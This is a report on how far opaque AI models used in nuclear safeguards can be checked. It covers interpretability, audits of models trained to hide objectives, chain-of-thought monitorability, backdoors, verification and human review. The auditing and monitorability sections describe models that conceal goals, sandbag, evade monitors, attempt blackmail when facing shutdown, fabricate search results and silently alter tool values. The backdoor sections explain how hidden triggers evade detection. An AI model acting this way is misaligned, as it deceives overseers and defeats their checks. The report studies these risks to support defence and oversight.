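Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by building a replacement model. They trained a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of large parts of the original model, with a penalty for having many features active at once. Because few are active at a time, many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a capital city". The researchers then drew a graph of how the features influence each other on one particular text:

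influence of feature A on feature B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to a small Claude model, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the model used alongside the two-step reasoning. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The model then output "Sacramento".

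The researchers needed this test because a graph describes the replacement model, which can differ from the original. For each text, they add correction terms that make the two models agree exactly, so agreement on that text is guaranteed and isn't evidence that the models share a mechanism. Nobody can interpret the correction terms. The method also takes as given how information moves between words in the original model, and doesn't explain why it moves between those particular words.

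None of the published figures gives the share of a model's total behaviour that people now understand. They measure different things:

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model predicts the same next word as the original | 50% of test texts |
| Texts for which a graph gave "satisfying insight" | About a quarter |
| Explained behaviour lost when a graph is cut to a tenth of its features | 20% |
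| Variance in inner activity covered by the Jacobian lens | Never more than 10% |
| Exchanging an unspoken step gives the predicted answer | 54% to 70%, depending on the model |

The first figure comes from a small 18-layer model and excludes words that were easy to predict. The second is the researchers' own rough estimate, and Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph cut to a tenth of its size can still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so people have to group the features by hand to follow it. More than a year after *Circuit Tracing*, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists incomplete coverage and unwieldy graphs among the method's limitations.

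The last two rows come from Gurnee and colleagues, whose lens takes much less compute to use. When they asked a model how many legs there are on "the animal that spins webs", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. For a problem that required adding 4 and 17, doubling the result and adding 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers.

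The lens signals are a small share of the model's activity, but when the researchers removed the strongest ones, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero in the most severe version of the test. The model still classified the sentiment of a text and copied answers out of a document about as well as before, but its summaries got much worse. An inspectorate that uses language models to sort documents by relevance might therefore learn little from the lens, because sorting resembles the tasks that did not depend on those signals. It would probably learn more from the lens about a model that writes summaries.

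Even there, it can name only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and it lists them without showing how they relate. An analyst who saw "cask", "undeclared" and "Tuesday" could not tell whether the model was treating the cask or the document as undeclared.

### Auditing a model that conceals its objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective, to give auditors something definite to look for. Companies often train language models using a reward model, a program that scores their answers. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the researchers taught the language model that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to satisfy those biases without telling the user. Teams of auditors then tried to discover the objective. Some had black-box access, so they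 could only give the model text and read its replies, while others had white-box access and could inspect its internals.

Two black-box techniques used in that experiment have a model write text outside its role as an assistant. A chat model has learned to answer as an assistant, and it may have learned to withhold some information in that role. An auditor can instead have it write the user's next message or continue a piece of plain text outside any conversation. In either case, the output may include information that the assistant would withhold.

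Researchers later used the same model to test the Jacobian lens. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 strongest readings at the start of the model's replies, even for requests as unrelated as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the readings from a comparison model without the hidden objective, or in an older method's readings of the trained model. But the researchers knew the objective and could count the words that pointed to it. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen the two words among ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

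Testing auditing tools on one model cannot show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked. Another AI system questioned each model, using one set of tools at a time, and ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each set of tools and counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

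With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. A helper model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, and the auditor read the results. Tools for inspecting internals did worse overall than the black-box tool. On the group of models where they were most useful, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One of them, meant to make the target model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. The auditor sometimes used a tool too little or could not tell a real clue from noise.

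This auditor ran on a fairly small model, so specialists might get more out of the internal tools than it did. Even so, an inspectorate with a limited budget would probably learn more at present from a large and varied set of test inputs than from searching the model's internals. Both kinds of tool worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, and much less well on models that had learned from examples and then undergone the stronger training against confession. Someone who wanted to corrupt a safeguards model could choose the method that is harder to detect.

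Internal signals can reveal that a model has recognised a test, which testing by inputs and outputs may miss. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a fictional job with access to a company's emails, which showed that a manager was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. If the runs were independent, the formula for known events would support a rate below 1.7%. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Claude was reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed those signals, Claude wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%.

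The model still refused in most runs, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour. A cask detector has no comparable understanding of its situation, although an attacker could program one to behave differently during tests. The result is more relevant to language models that handle documents, which might behave better on obviously artificial test files than on real ones.

### Written reasoning about documents

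The IAEA already has an in-house chatbot for administrative support, and language models could also search or summarise safeguards documents. Many language models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If an analyst asks which of 40 documents mention equipment for handling spent fuel, the model might write a page explaining why it excluded 37 of them, then list the other three. That page seems to give a readable account of the decision, which camera models cannot provide.

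A model's written reasoning is useful as evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the answer. A model learns to write text that reads like good reasoning, and that text can be sensible and relevant even when something else determined the answer. For example, the model might write that it set a document aside as a duplicate when it actually gave little weight to anything from an unfamiliar publisher.

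Sometimes an analyst does not need the explanation because the source is available. Gurnee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude received a wrong value from a software tool and replaced it with the correct one without telling anybody. In the earlier plutonium example, the books show 410 kg and the measurement 408.9 kg. If a model similarly took the measurement for a typing error and wrote 410 kg in its summary, the summary would omit the 1.1 kg difference that the operator may have to explain. Anyone who compared the summary with the original report would notice the change.

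Omissions are harder to catch. In another case, Claude was given fabricated search results, and the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as it read them. Claude had correctly judged that somebody was trying to manipulate it, but its reply left out those results and reported others that it had made up. An analyst looking for undeclared nuclear activities would want to know that someone had planted false documents, possibly more than anything else in the summary.

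Researchers can test faithfulness by altering the written steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or rephrased it. If deleting the second half of the reasoning doesn't change the answer, that half was probably unnecessary. If an inserted error carries through to the answer, the model was using that step. The results vary with the model, the task and the form of the reasoning, so good results on school mathematics would not show that a model's reasoning about procurement records is faithful.

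### What hint experiments measure

Another approach is to influence the answer in a known way and see whether the written reasoning admits it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out a typical procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers ask again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a randomly chosen option other than the model's first answer.
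3. They keep only the questions for which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether its reasoning for the new answer mentions the hint.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with four options each. After seeing the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 60 questions and mentions the hint in 24 of those, which gives a faithfulness score of 40%. But some models change their answers when asked twice, even without a hint. If this model also switched to one of the two remaining options on 20 questions, or about ten for each option, then about ten of the 60 switches were probably also due to chance. If none of those ten mentioned the hint, the score for switches caused by the hint is 24 out of 50, or 48%.

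Counting mentions of a hint is also a disputed way to measure faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. It also warns that searching the text for the hint can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that played no part in its reasoning. For an inspectorate, an omission would still be serious if a state could plant the omitted influence.

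*Lie to Me* reports that three models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. This finding comes from tests with only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, and one collection of exam questions. Another study found that the working notes of such models may be more faithful than the explanations they show to users. An inspectorate that buys a language model should therefore ask whether it will get the working notes.

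Hint experiments are easy to adapt to safeguards. Testers could add a line to a relevant document saying that an earlier analyst had judged the document unimportant, then compare how the model ranks it with and without the line. If the document drops from second place to thirtieth and the model's reasoning doesn't mention the line, the inspectorate has learned that the model is easy to steer and that the influence will not show in its explanations. The test requires no access to the model's internals, and testers can repeat it with hundreds of documents in a day.

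With access to the internals, verifiers could compare the written steps with the computation behind them. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes tracing a graph of the computation for selected sentences and looking for mismatches with the sentences' content. But the graphs come from a replacement model, so a mismatch could also be due to an error in that model.

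### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought can be useless to someone looking for misconduct even if every statement in it is true, because the model may have left out the fact that mattered. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect what they are looking for. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, treats monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

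OpenAI released Astra, its most capable widely available model, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

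OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. It also found no sign that the model conceals hidden reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues report a consistent result, in which suppressing the lens signals damaged Claude's mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, some of the reasoning must be in the written steps, where a monitor can read it.

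The system card also reports the decrease in OpenAI's standard evaluations, not just in tests where the model was told to hide. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for the earlier model. A model that writes less gives a monitor less to read, but here monitorability was usually lower even at comparable lengths.

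Setting one document aside takes little reasoning, so a model may be able to do it without writing down its real reasons. An inspectorate that had approved an older model partly because its reasoning was easy to follow could not assume the same of a more accurate replacement from the same supplier. The inspectorate would have to repeat the hint tests on the new model, using the kinds of documents it handles.

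## What testing and inspection cannot establish

Testers can check an opaque model only in part. Hint tests reveal only the influences that testers think to try, and the other checks have similar gaps. Some faults appear too rarely for random tests to catch. An attacker can design hidden behaviour that no practical search would find. Proving something useful about every possible input takes a lot of computation, and sometimes nobody can state what to prove.

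### Faults on rare inputs

Suppose a camera model misses one cask transfer in a million. Testers would need about 3 million independent random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, by the formula for known events. A pond with 20 transfers a year would take 150,000 years to provide that many.

Van Omen and Morrow's radiation models can process 50,000 spectra a second, so testing them on 3 million would take only a minute. But testers need to know the right answer for each spectrum, and in practice only a simulator can supply that many spectra with known answers. The tests therefore cover only the conditions that the simulator's developers thought to include.

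Aviation engineers have tested on nearly this scale. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied neural networks for a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to prove that faulty behaviour was absent. If the encounters were independent random samples, they had a 78% chance of exposing a fault that occurs in one in a million encounters.

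An accidental fault this rare would cause one missed transfer at a fuel pond every 50,000 years on average, which hardly matters unless someone can produce the rare input on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a model for approving loans. Random spot checks confirm the model's accuracy but fail to detect wrong decisions on rare inputs, and a dishonest supplier could sell the bank's customers instructions for producing those inputs. A state could exploit such a fault in a cask model in the same way.

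Testers can do far better than random sampling if they guess where the fault lies. If the model misses half of all casks under a tarpaulin, five staged transfers with a tarpaulin have a 97% chance of exposing the fault, however rare tarpaulins are in ordinary footage. But testers cannot guess a mark that an attacker has trained the model to ignore. A sticker with a five-by-five grid of black or white squares can have about 34 million patterns, not counting changes in size or position. To find the right one, testers need a way to search the model itself.

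### Hidden behaviour that no feasible test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that testers can fail to find a backdoor, a hidden mechanism for controlling a model's answers, however cleverly they search. They consider a supplier who trains a model for a customer and keeps a secret key. The key lets the supplier change any input very slightly so that the model gives whatever answer the supplier wants. On ordinary inputs, the model is as accurate as one without a backdoor.

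The proofs cover two kinds of tester:

| What the tester can do | Models covered | What the tester cannot do in a feasible time | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on any input | Any classifier | Find a single input on which the altered and original models differ | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Models from two fairly simple training methods | Distinguish a model with a backdoor from an honest one | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve |

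Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind, and much of internet security depends on similar ones. In the first case, even someone who has seen altered inputs cannot construct a new one, so an inspectorate that caught one doctored file could not use it to identify others that would work.

The first result does not cover testers who can open the model. The second does, but only for models that use random features, including a network with a single hidden layer. The deep convolutional networks that review camera images are not among these models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question. They have therefore shown that no feasible inspection can find every backdoor in every kind of model, but not that a supplier could hide one in a cask detector from an inspector who has its weights.

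The attack also requires precise control over the input. In the loan example, a customer might change the last few digits of the amount requested. A state that controls only the scene in front of a sealed camera would find it much harder to set individual pixels. An operator who submits process data or documents as files controls every digit, so models that read those files are more exposed.

### Trusted training and removal without detection

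The most direct defence is to control the training. An inspectorate can train the model itself or ask for a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed an agreed procedure. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the program, because controlling those numbers alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. Producing the proof also takes considerably more work than the training. More seriously, the proof works only if the inspectorate knows how to train the model and needs the supplier just for computing power, because a supplier hired for its expertise chooses the procedure itself.

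Euratom inspectors already have this protection for the small classifiers they train themselves, but not for the vision model underneath.

Cleaning a finished model may not disable a backdoor. The inspectorate could train the model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors survive this. It could also add random noise to each input to disrupt the small alterations that trigger a backdoor, but it would need to know roughly how large those alterations are. An attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it, and enough noise to defeat every alteration may make the model useless.

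In some cases, people can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. One of their examples is a program that does addition and subtraction on a fixed range of numbers. Suppose the range is 0 to 99, so that the program keeps only the last two digits of a sum and adds 100 to a negative result. It is wrong for 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and 7 + 5 happens to be one of them. Instead of entering 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 38, and enters three other calculations:

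7 + 38 = 45

5 − 38 = 67

45 + 67 = 12

The result is right, although the program never received 7 + 5. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, since 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61. The user repeats the procedure with other random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct.

This works because people can work out the answer to one addition from the answers to others. Goldwasser and Shafer's group extended the idea to tasks in which the true answers are close to a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple rules, such as a small decision tree. Their methods need no access to the weights and no trust in the supplier, but they depend on the task closely fitting one of these forms. Nobody knows how to use a model's scores for random other images to work out whether a particular image shows a cask.

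Isotope estimates come closer to meeting the assumption, because the spectrum of a mixture is roughly the sum of the spectra of its parts. But if a linear formula described the task well enough, an inspectorate could probably fit one itself and have a model it could interpret. The researchers call their results preliminary.

### What the TrojAI programme found

These proofs do not show how hard it is to find the backdoors that attackers plant in practice. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, studied this in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams received sets of models, some clean and some with a planted backdoor, and wrote programs to tell them apart. Separate test teams then ran these programs on models that the researchers had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall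 and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's findings.

The teams settled on two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when reference models were available for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to find an input pattern that would set off the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew. Both methods needed substantial rework for each new type of data, and detectors easily became too closely fitted to the models used to develop them.

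An inspectorate with small classifiers is fairly well placed to use weight analysis, because it could build the reference set that the method needs by training many clean versions and many with deliberate backdoors.

Testers scored a detector by how often it would rank a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a round with large language models whose planted triggers worked more than 95% of the time, the four best detectors all scored 1. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was about 0.5. In an earlier round with models that answered questions about a text, less reliable triggers lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

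A perfect score against one kind of attack is weak evidence about another. However, an unreliable trigger would be less useful against camera review, because if a single image above the threshold is enough to flag a transfer, the trigger has to work in every image of the transfer to hide it.

Even when a program recovers a trigger, people may not recognise it. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers that programs had recovered from an image classifier, choosing from eight options each time. With one team's method, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 3% recognised an apple, which is worse than guessing. An inspector who didn't know what the trigger looked like could not search old footage for it.

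The test teams also trained probes on 40 language models to detect when a backdoor was active. The probes' average score was 0.998 for models that had learned to give the attacker's chosen response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for models where the response could come anywhere later. Training the probes required examples containing the trigger, so this method is useful for studying a known backdoor but not for finding out whether a model has one.

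Detectors also raised alarms about clean models that had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and warn that attackers can exploit them just like planted triggers. The lamp at the fuel pond would be an example. Such an alarm would point to a real fault in the model, even though nobody had tampered with it.

Nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. The programme's repair methods reduced the danger, but nobody could be certain the backdoor was entirely gone. Reese and colleagues leave cryptographically secure backdoors to future research, so the programme's successes do not contradict the 2022 proofs.

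### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead of a sample of tests. It can guarantee that a network has some property for every input in a defined set. Consider an invented network that scores an image of a cask while the lamp's brightness, x, varies from 0 to 1. It has two hidden neurons, a and b, each of which gives 0 whenever its sum is negative:

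a = max(0, x − 0.5)

b = max(0, 0.5 − x)

score = 0.76 + 0.3a + 0.3b

The threshold is a score of 0.80. Testers who try the image with the lamp off and then at full brightness get 0.91 both times. A verification program instead covers every brightness by dividing the range into two cases. Below a brightness of 0.5, the score falls steadily from 0.91 to 0.76 as the lamp gets brighter. Above 0.5, it climbs back to 0.91. The claim that the score is at least 0.80 at every brightness is therefore false, and 0.5 is a counterexample. But the claim is true for every brightness from 0 to 0.3, where the score never falls below 0.82. Tests at particular brightnesses could not establish this, because infinitely many others lie between them.

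Each neuron can be on or off, so n neurons can give up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 neurons in each of the aircraft networks. Katz and colleagues avoided most of this work by splitting the problem into cases only where necessary. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. They took about 11 hours to prove, for 42 networks, that the system would never report "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property took more than four days to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more.

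Katz and colleagues also proved that verification is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for verifying every network could be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Their proof uses a standard logic puzzle, in which the solver must set each of many variables to "true" or "false" so that every condition in a list holds. They showed how to build, for any such puzzle, a network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) extends the result to simple properties of networks with just one layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a bound missing from an earlier argument.

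NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many real networks are easier. Researchers compare their verification programs in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe problems of very different sizes, including these:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Property to prove or disprove |
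|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice over ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the image |
| VGGNet-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

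The organisers set these sizes, but programs cannot prove every property they are given for networks this large. A question about one pixel of an image is also much easier than a question about all its pixels. The designers of the transformer problems had to make the networks shallow and narrow, and the networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The largest network was in the competition again in 2026, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls neural network verification "an open problem".

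The program that won in both years, α,β-CROWN, starts by calculating limits for each neuron instead of going through the cases. In the lamp example, a and b each lie between 0 and 0.5, so the score cannot exceed 0.76 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.06. That limit is correct but loose. The real maximum is 0.91, because a and b are never both positive. If a limit is too loose to settle the question, the program splits the problem into parts and recalculates the limit for each. For brightness below 0.5, a is 0 and the limit becomes 0.91.

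A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and in 2025 it included problems with hidden counterexamples to expose faulty programs. Rounding adds uncertainty because many programs assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one system and not on another. An inspectorate should therefore ask for a margin, such as a proof that the score stays above 0.801 when the threshold is 0.80.

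### Why opaque models are checkable in principle

An opaque model can still be checked, because the network is a fixed, finite calculation once training has ended. For networks whose neurons work like the two in the lamp example, Katz and colleagues proved that their method can always reach a proof or a counterexample in a finite number of steps. For any network on a digital computer, a program could also use the cruder method of trying every possible image, because the number of images is finite.

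The obstacle to proving how a network will decide is the amount of computation required. The number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has more than 24,000 digits. Retraining adds to the work because it produces a different network that needs a new proof.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved limits on what verification can achieve with a feasible amount of computation. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no slight change to an input can fool. If a supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier trained by this method, slight changes could fool that classifier on every input, yet no feasible test would distinguish it from an honest one. A fast program that certified the honest classifiers as robust would be such a test, so no such program could exist.

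### Writing the property down

Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem of specification, which is stating exactly what to prove. Each aircraft network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), so an engineer can define "close and directly ahead" as a range for each input. Nobody can define "diversion" as a condition on pixels, and the pixels may not even contain the answer, because a declared transfer and an undeclared one can look identical. The presence of a cask is visible in the image, but if engineers could write an exact condition for it, they would not need to train a network to detect it.

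Researchers usually prove something more modest, called local robustness. They prove that one image's label stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. In the transformer problems, that amount was one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image, and switching off the lamp would change many pixels by far more. A robust model can also be inaccurate. For example, a model that gave every image a score of 0.05 would be perfectly robust but would never find a cask.

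Kaulen and colleagues describe a problem closer to camera review, in which a program has to prove that an object detector will still find the same object, with confidence above a threshold, after any small change to the image. To make this manageable, the designers used images of only 52 by 52 pixels and replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network.

Another approach is to put a second network in front of the one under test. In one competition problem, the second network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verification program has to prove that the tested network reports roughly that distance. The property then concerns distance instead of pixels. A developer could similarly generate pond images from a cask's position and the lamp's brightness, and try to prove that the model flags the cask at every position and brightness within a range.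 The proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, and someone would still have to test whether those resemble real footage.

Requirements are easier to specify for physical measurements. One competition problem requires the power at each point in an electricity grid to balance. Another requires an estimate of wear in aircraft parts to move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. An inspectorate could require that a model's plutonium score never fall when counts are added to plutonium's peaks and the rest of the spectrum is unchanged. A proof that the model meets this requirement would rule out one kind of fault over a range of spectra, including many that no tester had tried, but it would not show that the model detects plutonium in all of them.

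Developers can also design a model so that there is less to prove. In a strict concept bottleneck with ten yes-or-no concepts, the decision stage has only 2^10, or 1,024, possible inputs, and a program can run them all almost instantly. Inspectors can then check, for example, that every combination with a cask in view, the crane attached and movement towards the door leads to an alarm. Checking every input proves how that stage behaves, so an attacker cannot hide a trigger in it. Inspectors still have to use real images to test the stage that turns pixels into concepts, which may contain rare faults and hidden triggers that they miss.

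## Human review, inspectors' access and repeated checks

Rare faults and hidden triggers that survive every test would matter less if a person caught the errors they cause. But an inspector who checks the system's output can catch false alarms at most, although people often defend automated review by saying that this check keeps all the machine's mistakes out of safeguards conclusions.

### Errors a reviewer can see

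Inspectors who review only the events a camera model flags can correct its false alarms but not its misses. They can dismiss a passing forklift after seeing the images, but they never see a cask that the model scores at 0.30, too low to flag. Suppose a pond has 100 transfers, the model misses five, and inspectors judge every flagged event perfectly. The review removes all the false alarms but leaves all five misses. Inspectors can find some misses by sampling the events that the software set aside, but as the arithmetic for the Euratom tool showed, finding a few takes a large sample.

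Some systems show the reviewer everything and mark what the model has found, so the reviewer can also catch what the model missed. Researchers at Sandia measured how often people catch these misses.

### Sandia's experiments with a fallible model

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments with a simple search task. Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background, and participants had to say whether one of them was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters had off-centre crossbars. Each person saw 120 images, 72 of which contained a target. In four of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly picked out. There was no real model, and the researchers placed the boxes themselves so they could control how often a box was wrong. They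 told participants that the boxes might not always be right. After they removed people who had clicked at random or scored below 60%, 1,435 participants remained.

Without boxes, people were right on 80% of images and found about 74% of the targets. In the second experiment, boxes that were right 90% of the time raised overall accuracy to 96%, and even boxes that were right half the time raised it to 87%. The picture changes for the images on which the boxes were wrong:

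| Participants | Error in the boxes | Corrected when boxes were 70% right | 80% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with a record of good results, mixed errors | False alarm | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Workers with a record of good results, mixed errors | Missed target | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Other workers, one kind of error only | False alarm | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Other workers, one kind of error only | Missed target | 48% | 43% | 37% |

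People only had to look at the letter inside the box to correct a false alarm, but they had to search the whole image unprompted to correct a miss. They seemed to correct fewer errors as the boxes became more reliable, although the trend in the second group was too weak to rule out chance.

Matzen and colleagues point out that people shown a model's boxes were less likely to find a target the model had missed than people working without them. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose which participants to keep in the analysis. Someone who made no effort in the unaided experiment would probably score below 60% and be excluded, while someone who copied boxes that were 90% right would score about 90% and be kept. This does not as easily explain why workers with good records also found only 52% of the targets that the best of the three models missed. That figure is based on four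 images per person.

Instructions made some difference, though seldom the one the researchers intended. When the boxes were 70% right, people told that images *without* a target mattered most found 51% of the missed targets, compared with 28% for people told simply to categorise every image correctly. This was apparently because the first group searched the unmarked images more thoroughly. Telling people specifically to watch for missed targets didn't help. They found about 30%, slightly fewer than people given only a general warning about errors.

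The participants earned two dollars each, got no feedback and had nothing at stake. An inspector has far more reason to be careful, but must also stay alert through months of footage rather than 120 images.

### Whether expertise protects a reviewer

In a task closer to safeguards, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, asked people to find cooling towers in photographs that also showed smokestacks, windmills and steam. The suggestions people received were right 80% of the time. Correct suggestions helped both novices and nuclear fuel cycle experts. Wrong suggestions made novices do worse than they did with none, but left the experts' accuracy about the same. An earlier presentation of this line of work, *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021),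 showed that simulated model output lowered accuracy on photographs with no cooling tower, so a model may do net harm on some images.

Radiologists did much worse than Sandia's experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

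The two results can both be right. An expert recognises a cooling tower at a glance, but rating a mammogram means choosing a point on a graded scale, where a suggestion one step off still looks reasonable. Sandia also tested only a small number of experts. Interpreting an odd pattern in a reprocessing plant's tank levels is more like rating a mammogram than recognising a cask in good light is, so an inspectorate should expect its experts to be more easily misled by a wrong suggestion when they review process data.

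Gastelum and colleagues recommend that developers lower thresholds to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, tailor models to users with different levels of expertise, and settle for reasonable performance rather than pursue small gains. Lower thresholds suit camera review, but people start to ignore a system that raises too many alarms. Tailoring matters even among inspectors, because Gastelum and colleagues expect them to decide more like novices when they see unfamiliar equipment. Settling for reasonable performance, however, does not suit camera review. In the experiments, a person looked at every image and could correct a miss. When software chooses which events people review, a miss is usually final, and cutting the miss rate from 2% to 1% halves the number of transfers that nobody sees.

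### Explanations, warnings and second opinions

Showing the reviewer the model's reasons can make a wrong suggestion more persuasive. Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, tested 14 specialists whose job is to decide whether documents contain classified information. When a machine-learning model wrongly labelled a classified passage "unclassified" and highlighted the terms behind its decision, the specialists' accuracy fell by 25% compared with no suggestion. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a wrong suggestion came without an explanation.

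That contrast is only suggestive. The unexplained suggestions came from a different, rule-based model, so the explanation was not the only difference. If the researchers divided the wrong suggestions evenly between the models, the 25% is also based on only 28 decisions. In a second experiment with seven specialists and full-length documents, correct suggestions doubled accuracy on classified documents. But people who accepted a wrong "unclassified" label were more confident than people who rightly rejected one, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to which decisions need a second review.

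Recent studies differ on how much people defer to language models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions chosen because confidence was low. The AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. People who saw its leading answers did much better on the 46 but no better on the 76, where they adopted a wrong answer more often than not. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found the opposite tendency in teams answering questions with AI help. The teams abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice in only 1.7% of cases, and failed to take correct advice in 3.9%.

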